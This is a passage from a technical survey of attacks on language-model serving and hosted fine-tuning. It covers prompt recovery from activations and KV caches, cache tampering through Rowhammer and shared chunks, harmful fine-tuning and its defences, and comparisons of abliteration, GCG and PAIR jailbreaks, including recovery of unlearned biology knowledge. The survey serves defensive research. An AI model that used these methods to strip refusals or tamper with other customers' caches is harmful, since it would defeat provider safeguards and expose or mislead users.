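Light noise gives little privacy, and heavy noise makes the model useless. Fan and Wang found the same in newer models. Their attack still recovered 92% of tokens from Qwen3 30B when the noise was low enough to leave the answers usable.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose limiting the information instead. After each of the client's layers, they insert a small trained network, an adapter, that squeezes each vector of 4,096 numbers down to 256 and expands it again. If $A$ is what the client sends and $x$ is the prompt, any attack's chance of recovering the whole prompt is at most

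$$\frac{I(x;A) + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

where $I(x;A)$ is the number of bits that $A$ reveals about $x$, and $N$ is the number of possible prompts. An attacker can undo a fixed, reversible change to the activations, so such a change does not reduce $I$. One version of the adapter, which added a small correction to each vector instead of replacing it, held the attacker used in its training to about 50% of tokens. A newly trained attacker recovered more than 85%.

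Against a newly trained attacker, the squeezing adapters reduced the share of tokens recovered from 88.7% to 53.7% on medical text and from 96.7% to 53.8% on legal text. They also increased perplexity from 25.9 to 60.1 on medical text and from 7.8 to 11.9 on legal text, and response time by 6% to 8%. The paper's comparison with other defences gives slightly better figures for the adapters, but those figures match its results for the attacker trained alongside the adapters. In one airline review, the attacker recovered the airline's name but got the route wrong.

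PriPert, Fan and Wang's defence, sets a given number of activation values to zero, chosen to damage a reconstruction as much as possible. With half the values removed, their attack recovered 41% of tokens from Qwen3 30B, compared with 96% when the client removed the smallest values instead. A judge model rated the answers 2.7 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 2.0 for removing the smallest values and 3.75 when PriPert removed a tenth of the values. The client's processing time rose from about 1.0 to 4.4 seconds per thousand tokens.

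A defence can also look stronger than it is if only one measure is reported. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each activation with a decoy from earlier text. The attacker recovered at most 1.5% of passages in full, but 83% to 91% of tokens and about half to two-thirds of the names. The defence also raised perplexity by 27% to 32%. Cryptographic methods could prevent any leak to the server, but Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a running time of 14 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

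### What a KV cache reveals

Keys and values are activations multiplied by fixed matrices, so they also contain information about the prompt. Servers save computation by keeping them between requests and sharing them among prompts that begin with the same text.

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out that services encrypt their traffic with users but almost always store and move the cache unencrypted. Encrypting so much data would slow down replies. Even some services that run models inside trusted hardware, which protects memory from the server's owner, keep the cache outside that hardware to improve performance.

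Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and a copy of the cache, and tried to recover 1,000 real chat messages from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One approach was to reverse the matrix multiplication that produced the keys and values. This works for the first layer of some older models, where the matrix is square. It failed for Llama 3.1 8B, which computes keys of 1,024 numbers from vectors of 4,096 at each layer.

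Compression does not stop an attacker from comparing guesses with the cache. Luo and colleagues ran candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and compared the results with the stolen cache, and they needed only one layer. With a general rule for recognising a match, they scored between 0.36 and 0.84 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Scores rose to at least 0.98 in all five models when the attacker could also observe the cache for known text and use it to tune the rule to the model.

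The attacker needs the target model's weights or similar ones. Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using the original model's weights, and scored 0.87 from the first layer but only 0.12 from the middle one. Using the first LLaMA model's weights against Llama 2 failed completely. A less exact method loads the entire stolen cache into the model and has the model restate the cache's contents. This scored 0.42 on average, and Luo and colleagues expect it to work even if the engine has discarded part of the cache to save memory.

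Their defence, KV-Cloak, disguises each block of the cache before storing it. If the rows of $K$ are the keys of the tokens in one block, the engine stores

$$K' = S P K M$$

where $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that the engine can reverse, and $P$ puts the tokens in a new random order for each block. The order doesn't matter to the model, because each key already encodes its token's position and attention adds up the values in any order. Without $P$, someone able to submit chosen text and see the stored result could solve for the secret matrices. A block of 16 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{13}$ possible orders, not many by cryptographic standards, so the scheme also depends on $S$ and $M$ staying secret. Luo and colleagues report that KV-Cloak reduced all their reconstructions to random noise with almost no loss of accuracy, and in most cases less than 1% added delay. It protects a cache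 in storage or in transit, but not from an operator who can read the engine's memory while it runs.

If a server shares cached text between customers, a customer with no access to the cache can still tell from the delay before a reply whether somebody recently sent the same text. The reply starts sooner if the server already has the keys and values for the start of the prompt. Luo and colleagues consider this attack impractical against vLLM because an attacker would have to guess a full block of 16 tokens at once, but their calculation treats every combination of tokens as equally likely. An attacker who knows the wording of a form and is missing only a name or a number would need far fewer guesses. Operators can prevent the attack by isolating each customer's cache, but the server must then compute shared text again for every customer.

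### Changing answers through the cache

Altering the keys and values stored in a model's cache can change its answer without changing the visible prompt or the weights. Published attacks differ mostly in how the attacker tampers with the cache. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) writes to the cache directly. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) uses a hardware fault to make the engine read the wrong entries. It also describes two earlier attacks, CacheTrap and one by Yamamoto and Matsuura, that corrupt the entries themselves. In *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only submits text.

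| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect | Where it was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| History Swapping (Ganesh and colleagues) | Read and write access to the cache in storage or in transit | The answer changes topic | In simulation, with no serving engine named |
| Single bit flip (Yamamoto and Matsuura) | A hardware fault in stored values | The answer changes | On vLLM, with the fault simulated in software |
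| CacheTrap | Hardware faults in stored values | The model behaves as the attacker chose | Effect on the model and physical fault shown separately |
| BlockJack (Wang and colleagues) | A hardware fault in the table of cache addresses | Another customer's text leaks, or their answer changes | On vLLM with physical faults; on SGLang and Sonar with simulated ones |
| HijackKV (Zhang and colleagues) | Ordinary requests to a server that reuses text chunks across customers | Other customers' answers change | On several published methods of reusing caches |

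Direct write access is the greatest privilege in the table, but it did not give Ganesh and colleagues reliable control. They asked four Qwen3 models about making espresso and, partway through the answer, replaced part of the cache with entries from an explanation of how stars evolve. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, all of which replaced entries at every layer. The design implies 108 such runs, so about 59% of them succeeded.

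The results were also hard to predict. In one series with Qwen3 8B, replacing a quarter of the recent entries changed the topic only after about 800 more tokens. Replacing half made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space. Replacing three-quarters changed the topic at once, though the model still ended with a summary table about coffee. Since both topics were harmless, the experiment doesn't show whether such tampering can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

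A hardware fault gives less control over what changes, but the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the cache. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Most random flips in weights or cached values do little harm, because models tolerate small errors, so an attacker has to find the few bits that matter. Wang and colleagues targeted the table that records where each part of the cache is stored. For a token at position $p$ in request $u$, the engine looks up the block

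$$b = T_u\big[\lfloor p/B \rfloor\big]$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens per block and $T_u$ is the request's row in the table. With 16 tokens per block, the token at position 20 is in the request's second block. If a fault changes the entry for that block from 7 to 12, the engine reads block 12, which may belong to another customer.

The effect depends on whose entry changes. A fault in the attacker's row can bring the victim's text into the attacker's answer, as Wang and colleagues showed with seven models from four families. A fault in the victim's row makes the victim's answer draw on text the attacker supplied. In 248 medical scenarios, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question. An attacker can't always predict which block the changed entry will point to, so the fault may affect or expose a random customer.

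To stop this attack, the engine has to verify that each block belongs to the request that is reading it. Encrypting the cached entries or checking their contents for changes would not necessarily help, since the entries are genuine and only the address is wrong. Wang and colleagues reported the problem in September 2026, and the developers of vLLM and Sonar confirmed it and proposed patches that add the ownership check. Wang and colleagues found that the patches work, but note that checking blocks while the model runs slows it somewhat. The ownership check would not detect History Swapping, which changes the contents of blocks that do belong to the request, so protection from both attacks requires checking contents as well as addresses.

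HijackKV requires no special access, but it depends on a newer way of sharing caches. Ordinary sharing reuses the cached entries for a piece of text only if everything before it is also identical, so the entries match what the model would have computed. To save more computation, some systems reuse a chunk's entries wherever the chunk appears. But beyond the first layer, a chunk's keys and values also depend on the text preceding it when the server first computed them. An attacker can therefore submit a widely used document, such as a company's FAQ, after text designed to influence the model. When another customer's prompt includes the same document, the server may reuse entries that still carry that influence.

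A filter that checks the victim's prompt will find nothing suspicious in it. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% with one attempt. The influence persisted after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. The same malicious text worked on several models, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

Systems that reuse chunks already recompute 10% to 20% of the entries, because mismatched context makes answers worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack remained effective even when the system recomputed half of them, and that compressing the cache did not prevent it. Keeping each customer's chunks separate would stop the attack from crossing between customers, and going back to ordinary sharing would remove the mismatch. Both changes would make the server process more text from scratch, which chunk reuse was meant to avoid.

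## Hosted fine-tuning

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot read a model's activations or write to them, but can have the provider change the weights that produce them. Fine-tuning can do everything a steering vector can, and more. However, the provider runs every step, so it can check the data, constrain the training, test the finished model and filter its answers.

### What the customer sends and gets back

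In supervised fine-tuning, the customer chooses a model to start from and uploads a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the reply the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Google's customers can also set the number of passes through the data, how fast the weights change, and the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that the service trains.

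The provider adjusts the weights to make the customer's replies more likely. For a prompt $x$ and a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. The provider's machines have to compute activations and gradients for every example, but the customer receives neither.

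The customer gets the name of the tuned model and can send it prompts like any other model. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint, or version of the model, at the end of each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. The customer uses a checkpoint by sending requests to its model name, although "checkpoint" usually means a file of weights. Google returns a name and a network address for the tuned model, an address for each checkpoint, and some training metrics. Neither company lists weights or activations among the results.

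In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a way of grading answers instead of example answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the grader is either the customer's own code or another model acting as a judge. To know what such a job will teach the model, a provider has to review the grader as well as the prompts.

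### From a trained bias to a steering vector

The connection with steering is easiest to see in a single matrix. Let $W_0$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and let $x$ now stand for its input. Suppose training adds a bias, a vector $b$ that does not depend on the input. The output becomes

$$W_0 x + b$$

and the model adds the same $b$ for every token of every prompt. This is activation addition, with $b$ as the steering vector, except that training finds $b$ by gradient descent instead of from average activations. Like abliteration, a trained bias also works in an engine with no steering functions.

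Hosted services often train a LoRA instead. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, for example, describes its service for OpenAI models this way. A LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + sBA, \qquad Wx = W_0 x + sB(Ax)$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The LoRA's rank is the number of rows in $A$, which equals the number of columns in $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 has 131,072 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

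With rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ a single column $b$, so the LoRA adds

$$s\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

A rank-1 LoRA adds a steering vector $b$ whose strength depends on the input: it is the dot product of $a$ and the input, multiplied by a scale $s$. Take $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (1, 0)$ and $s = 1$. For the input $(5, 2)$, the dot product is 4.6, so the LoRA adds $(4.6, 0)$. For the input $(4, -3)$, the dot product is zero, so it adds nothing. A bias of $(1, 0)$ would add $(1, 0)$ in both cases. A rank-16 LoRA can combine up to 16 such vectors in each matrix, each with its own strength.

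The change abliteration makes to a matrix, $-\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W_0$, has the same form. It is a rank-1 LoRA with $b = -\hat{r}$ and $a^\top = \hat{r}^\top W_0$. A customer who can only upload examples cannot set these values directly, but training on the examples may produce a change with a similar effect.

A LoRA can act almost like a bias if the inputs that occur in practice share a common component, because $a \cdot x$ can then be almost the same for all of them, so that the LoRA adds nearly a constant vector. It cannot reproduce a bias for every possible input, because it adds nothing when $x$ is zero. Unlike a single steering vector, a LoRA usually changes many layers at once, and in the matrices that compute queries and keys it directly alters how much each token attends to earlier ones.

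Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Anchor* that an attack requires little of this freedom. They used LoRAs of rank 1, fixed $A$ at random values and trained only $B$ on harmful examples. Training could therefore change which vector each LoRA added, but not how the vector's strength depended on the input. In every trial, the model began giving harmful answers.

A steering vector is still more convenient in some ways, because its user can change its strength between requests, whereas changing a tuned model requires more training. However, computing a steering vector requires read access to the model's activations, which a fine-tuning customer does not need.

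### Checks before and after training

Microsoft automatically screens training data when a customer uploads it. If it finds content above a set severity in categories such as violence or self-harm, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. This stops openly harmful datasets, including those from customers who did not realise what their data contained. Research, including *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), has found that screening the data is not enough on its own.

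Providers therefore also test the model after fine-tuning. OpenAI assesses its behaviour in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats, and sexual content involving minors. It limits the number of failed answers in each category and blocks the model from deployment if it exceeds any limit. Microsoft runs a similar test before making a fine-tuned model available.

Such a test measures what the customer could use, but only for the kinds of request it includes. A tuned model could pass a fixed test and still fail on other inputs, as Goyal and Daumé's steered models did. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

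*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* proposes a more flexible check, in which an AI agent audits each job and gives it a risk score. The agent receives the dataset and both the original and fine-tuned models, so it can look for changes in behaviour that the dataset alone would not reveal. The evaluation covered eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models in more than 1,400 audits.

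The last opportunity to intervene comes when somebody uses the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that rate the risk of each request. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access, usually after seven days. It can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual user. OpenAI describes this process for GPT-5 and later models, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family.

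A provider could also filter a tuned model's answers by reading its activations. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. They then trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. In the late layers, the classifiers scored above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, almost exactly as well as on the original models. The tuned models still computed the information a filter would need, although they no longer used it to refuse.

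Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for every model, so the result does not show that a classifier built for the original model would still work after fine-tuning. A provider might have to retrain its activation filters for each customer's model, or at least retest them.

### Constraining the training

Since the customer controls the data but not the training procedure, a provider can add safety goals to the training. Lu and colleagues designed such a defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, for a provider that doesn't inspect the data. In their experiments, harmful examples make up 10% of the attacker's otherwise ordinary dataset.

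Before training, the provider runs the original model on a few harmful prompts $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and records the final layer's vector at the last token of each, $h_0(p_k)$. During training, it adds a penalty for moving away from these vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert h(p_k) - h_0(p_k) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The logits depend directly on this vector, so if it stays where it was, the reply starts as it did before the fine-tuning, usually with a refusal. The defence depends on the provider's own read access to activations.

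Averaged over four ordinary tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 70.7% of harmful prompts after undefended training. With the penalty and eight prompts, the rate was 5.7%, and the model's average score on the customer's tasks was 78.2%, compared with 78.1%. The best of four earlier defences reduced the rate of harmful answers to 25.1%. But Lu and colleagues drew the attacker's examples, the provider's prompts and the test prompts from the same collection. Although no prompt appeared in more than one group, all three groups probably covered similar kinds of harm, which makes the test easier.

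Lu and colleagues chose the final vector because looser limits had failed. In one experiment, they kept the weights close to the originals during harmful training. The share of harmful answers still rose from 8% at an early stage to 73% at a late one, while the distance from the original weights barely changed. A provider therefore cannot judge a tuned model's safety by how far its weights have moved.

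The penalty directly protects only the start of a reply, and Tian and colleagues found that this may not be enough. After harmful fine-tuning without a defence, one coding model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal on 32 of the test requests. In 22 of those cases, it began by refusing but then produced harmful content.

The paper's own defence, SafeHold, covers the whole refusal. The provider prepares eight harmful prompts and a standard two-sentence refusal. At each training step, the provider adds two terms to the loss, one that keeps the probabilities for the first token close to the original model's and one that trains the model to give the complete refusal. SafeHold is designed for a more determined attacker, who wants help with malicious code and may submit an entirely harmful dataset.

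Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of harmful coding requests, the average attack success rate was 95.1% after undefended training and 23.1% with SafeHold. The defended models refused 2.7% of harmless requests in a separate test. Their solve rate on ordinary programming problems was 10 percentage points higher than that of the undefended models, but this comparison makes the defence look somewhat better than it is, because the undefended models had trained only on harmful examples.

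Tian and colleagues tested five earlier defences under the same conditions, including Lu and colleagues' method, and even with the best of them, attacks succeeded about 47% of the time on average. Lu and colleagues' method therefore did far worse in these tests than in their own paper. The two papers used different models, requests and judges, and every training example was harmful in Tian and colleagues' tests, compared with one in ten in Lu and colleagues'. A provider that chooses a defence for its results against a few harmful examples may get much less protection against someone who submits a whole dataset of them. Even with SafeHold, the models answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so the provider would still need to test and filter.

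Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, try to reduce what a model learns from harmful examples when the customer's dataset mixes them with harmless ones. Before offering the model for fine-tuning, the provider trains it so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During the customer's training, the provider gives less weight to examples that appear harmful. In a test without this defense, in which 20% of the examples were harmful, larger datasets made the model better at the customer's task but less safe. Limiting every customer to a small dataset would therefore protect safety but make the service less useful to customers.

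Defending at only one stage of fine-tuning doesn't seem to be enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against attacks from each stage, and found that a defence for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. All the training defences above also need the provider's cooperation, because someone who holds the weights can train without them.

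### Services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start doing so from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, the company extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

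Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with all models that customers have tuned from them. A model tuned on the last possible day would be available for about a week, unless the customer arranged dedicated capacity.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Mistral AI also generally recommends that customers start with prompting, because it is faster and takes fewer resources.

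Some OpenAI models may remain open to fine-tuning elsewhere for longer. Microsoft (2026) sets its own schedule. As of February, tuned GPT-4o models could run until 31 March 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models could run for a year after training on them ends.

Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also covers several sizes of Gemma 4, whose weights are public. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from several developers. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists those that customers can fine-tune, including Amazon's own Nova models, eight Llama and Claude models, and some image models. In February 2026, Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open models, including Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support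 for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

A provider's reasons for withholding a tuned model's weights depend on whether the original model's weights are public. If they are, the provider could give the customer the trained LoRA without revealing any secret, and the customer could add it to a downloaded copy of the model and read every activation. If the original weights are closed, the LoRA would be of little use without them, but it would reveal the dimensions of the matrices it modifies.

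The closed models that customers can tune are often older ones. The only Claude model on Amazon's list is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025. All of them are well behind the best open models of late 2026. An attacker who wants a capable model without refusals would therefore gain little from tuning them through a service that inspects the data and tests the result. An attacker would gain more if providers offered fine-tuning for their strongest closed models, which have abilities that no open model has yet.

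## Activation attacks, fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts compared

Someone who wants a model to answer harmful requests can write a jailbreak prompt, change the model's activations or fine-tune its weights, depending on their access. Anyone who can send text to the model can try a jailbreak prompt, and a customer of a hosted service may also be able to fine-tune. To change activations, an attacker needs control of the inference engine or an interface that accepts steering. Someone who has the weights can use all three methods and combine them.

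For someone with access to a model's internals, directional ablation is usually the easiest way to stop refusals and does the least harm to the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to suppress. Jailbreak prompts do worse in most tests, though the best can match fine-tuning. They are usually the only option for an ordinary customer of a closed model. These rankings come from studies that each cover only part of the comparison.

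### Ablation against jailbreak prompts

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a public test of attacks on language models, to compare abliteration with jailbreak prompts. They gave six abliterated models 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to identify the successful attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the rates for jailbreak prompts are HarmBench's own results.

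| Model | No attack | Human-written prompts | PAIR | GCG | Abliteration | Abliteration, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
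| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | 54.5 | not tested | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model answers it. GCG uses gradients to build a nonsense suffix for each request, so the attacker needs the weights of the target or of a similar model. Abliteration matched GCG on the two smaller Qwen models, even though it used the same edit for every request. GCG did better on Llama 2.

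Much of Llama 2's resistance came from its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before each conversation, which in Llama 2's case includes explicit safety guidelines. Without it, the success rate of abliteration on the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 4.4% to 62.9%. People who run a model themselves can leave the system prompt out, so the last column shows the realistic rates for them. Those rates can't be compared fairly with the prompt attacks, however, because HarmBench tested those with the system prompt, and they might also have done better without it. Removing the system prompt hardly changed the results for the Qwen models. Arditi and colleagues suspect that this difference is due partly to the prompts' wording and partly to how the two model families respond to system prompts.

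All six models are several generations old. In the more recent *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts of five simple kinds to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model rated 29% of the answers as at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. The most successful prompts disguised the request with a cipher, odd spelling or another language, and the judge rated 62% of the answers to these as at least partly harmful and 7% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman call these rates provisional because a preliminary check by a human labeller found much less harm. They also did not tailor any prompt to a particular model, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

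A jailbreak prompt can also make a model's answers worse, for example if the model fails to decode a disguised request. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which jailbreak prompts cut accuracy by up to 92% in models trained to refuse harmless topics.

Closed models are vulnerable too, though to differing degrees. Niloy and Rahaman mention an earlier study in which suffixes developed on the open model Vicuna succeeded 65% of the time against ChatGPT-4. In OpenAI's cyberattack tests, Astra refused far more jailbreak prompts than its predecessor, which suggests that a developer can make such attacks considerably harder from one model to the next.

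### Ablation against fine-tuning

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the safeguards of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by ablation and by fine-tuning. Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered models answered up to 95%. To estimate how much this matters, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two measurements:

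$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy on related questions} \times \text{share of dangerous requests answered}$$

A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it answers 5% of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it answers 95%. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards, so almost all of the increase in score came from compliance. The increase was larger in bigger models because their accuracy was higher. The score is only a proxy because accuracy is measured on harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model may be worse at the dangerous tasks.

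On harmless trivia questions, a judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models', with smaller losses in larger models. The ablated models' answers were about as good as the originals'. Multiple-choice tests did not reveal the damage from fine-tuning.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares abliteration with two kinds of training on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate harmful answers. Reinforcement learning used harmful requests without answers and rewarded the replies that a judge model rated most harmful. All three methods brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5 on plain requests. The table gives results from other tests as percentages. The last column is the share of harmful requests that received a compliant and valid answer, where "valid"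 means that the answer passed a check for made-up or useless content.

| Model | Method | School mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Valid harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abliteration | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
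| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning severely damaged Llama's performance in mathematics and coding, and produced fewer valid harmful answers than abliteration. But the training settings were not equal, because supervised fine-tuning needed longer training to reach similar compliance. Kabir and Tiganj warn that this may account for some of the damage.

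Reinforcement learning preserved test scores but made the models claim to do things they could not. When asked about things that do not exist, the Llama model trained this way made up an answer 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original and 12.5% for the abliterated version. An attacker who can't check the answers might therefore prefer abliteration, even though it produces valid harmful answers slightly less often.

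Abliteration works better on some recent models than on others. Young applied it to five pairs of older and newer open models and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each still refused. With methods that remove refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a method that adjusts the weights by optimisation, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. One edit made the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 refuse more than it had before. Young gave every method the same limited number of attempts, so an attacker who kept trying might reduce refusals further.

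### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. An attack then has to do more than stop refusals. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

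They attacked these models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks used gradient descent to find a small vector, which one attack added to the prompt's token embeddings and the other to the activations at a later layer. A third deleted the least important weights. The other three were fine-tuning on harmless text, fine-tuning on biology texts with a LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights on biology texts.

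Che and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions that have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. They rated each unlearning method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed, less the damage to general ability:

$$\text{unlearning score} = \frac{(A - A') - (U - U')}{A - 0.25}$$

Here $A$ and $U$ are accuracy on the biology test and general ability before unlearning, and $A'$ and $U'$ are the same measures afterward. The best method, representation rerouting, trains a model to send its activations in an unrelated direction when hazardous topics come up. It lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.64, for a score of $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$, where 1 is perfect.

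The table shows how far the best attack of each kind restored accuracy for four of the methods. The last column gives the quality of the models' written answers to ordinary questions before any attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
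| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

In the model trained with representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered about 5% of the lost accuracy and the best tampering attack recovered about 91%. A developer who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Only tamper attack resistance kept accuracy below 0.4 under tampering, but the model trained with it could barely write.

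Fine-tuning was especially effective. For six of the eight methods, one training step on a batch of harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. A provider that screened only for dangerous material would not have flagged those papers.

Across the 65 models, the two attacks that added vectors to embeddings or activations tended to succeed where the prompt attacks succeeded. In a statistical analysis, fine-tuning on biology texts showed a different pattern from all the other attacks. A plausible reason is that an added vector, like a prompt, leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training can repair the connections that unlearning disrupted.

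### Computing cost

Che and colleagues also measured how much computation each attack took to develop. A forward pass runs the model on some text, and a backward pass computes the gradients. In the last column, a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
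| BEAST (prompt found by searching for likely text) | 630 | 0 | 630 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 | 1,920 |
| AutoPrompt (prompt found with gradients) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 | 2,580–12,900 |
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 | 5,140–25,700 |
| Vector added to embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Deleting weights | 224 | 0 | 224 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 | 3–48 |

Fine-tuning took far less compute than any automated search for a prompt. The comparison is rough, because texts varied in length and a training step processes several at once. The paper also lists some fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, more than the 16 in its compute table. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between fine-tuning and GCG. Adding a vector took about as much compute as PAIR and more than BEAST, so tampering does not always take less compute than prompting.

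Arditi and colleagues estimate that directional ablation of a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. The attacker pays this once, whereas an attacker using GCG in its usual form has to build a new suffix for every request.

### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

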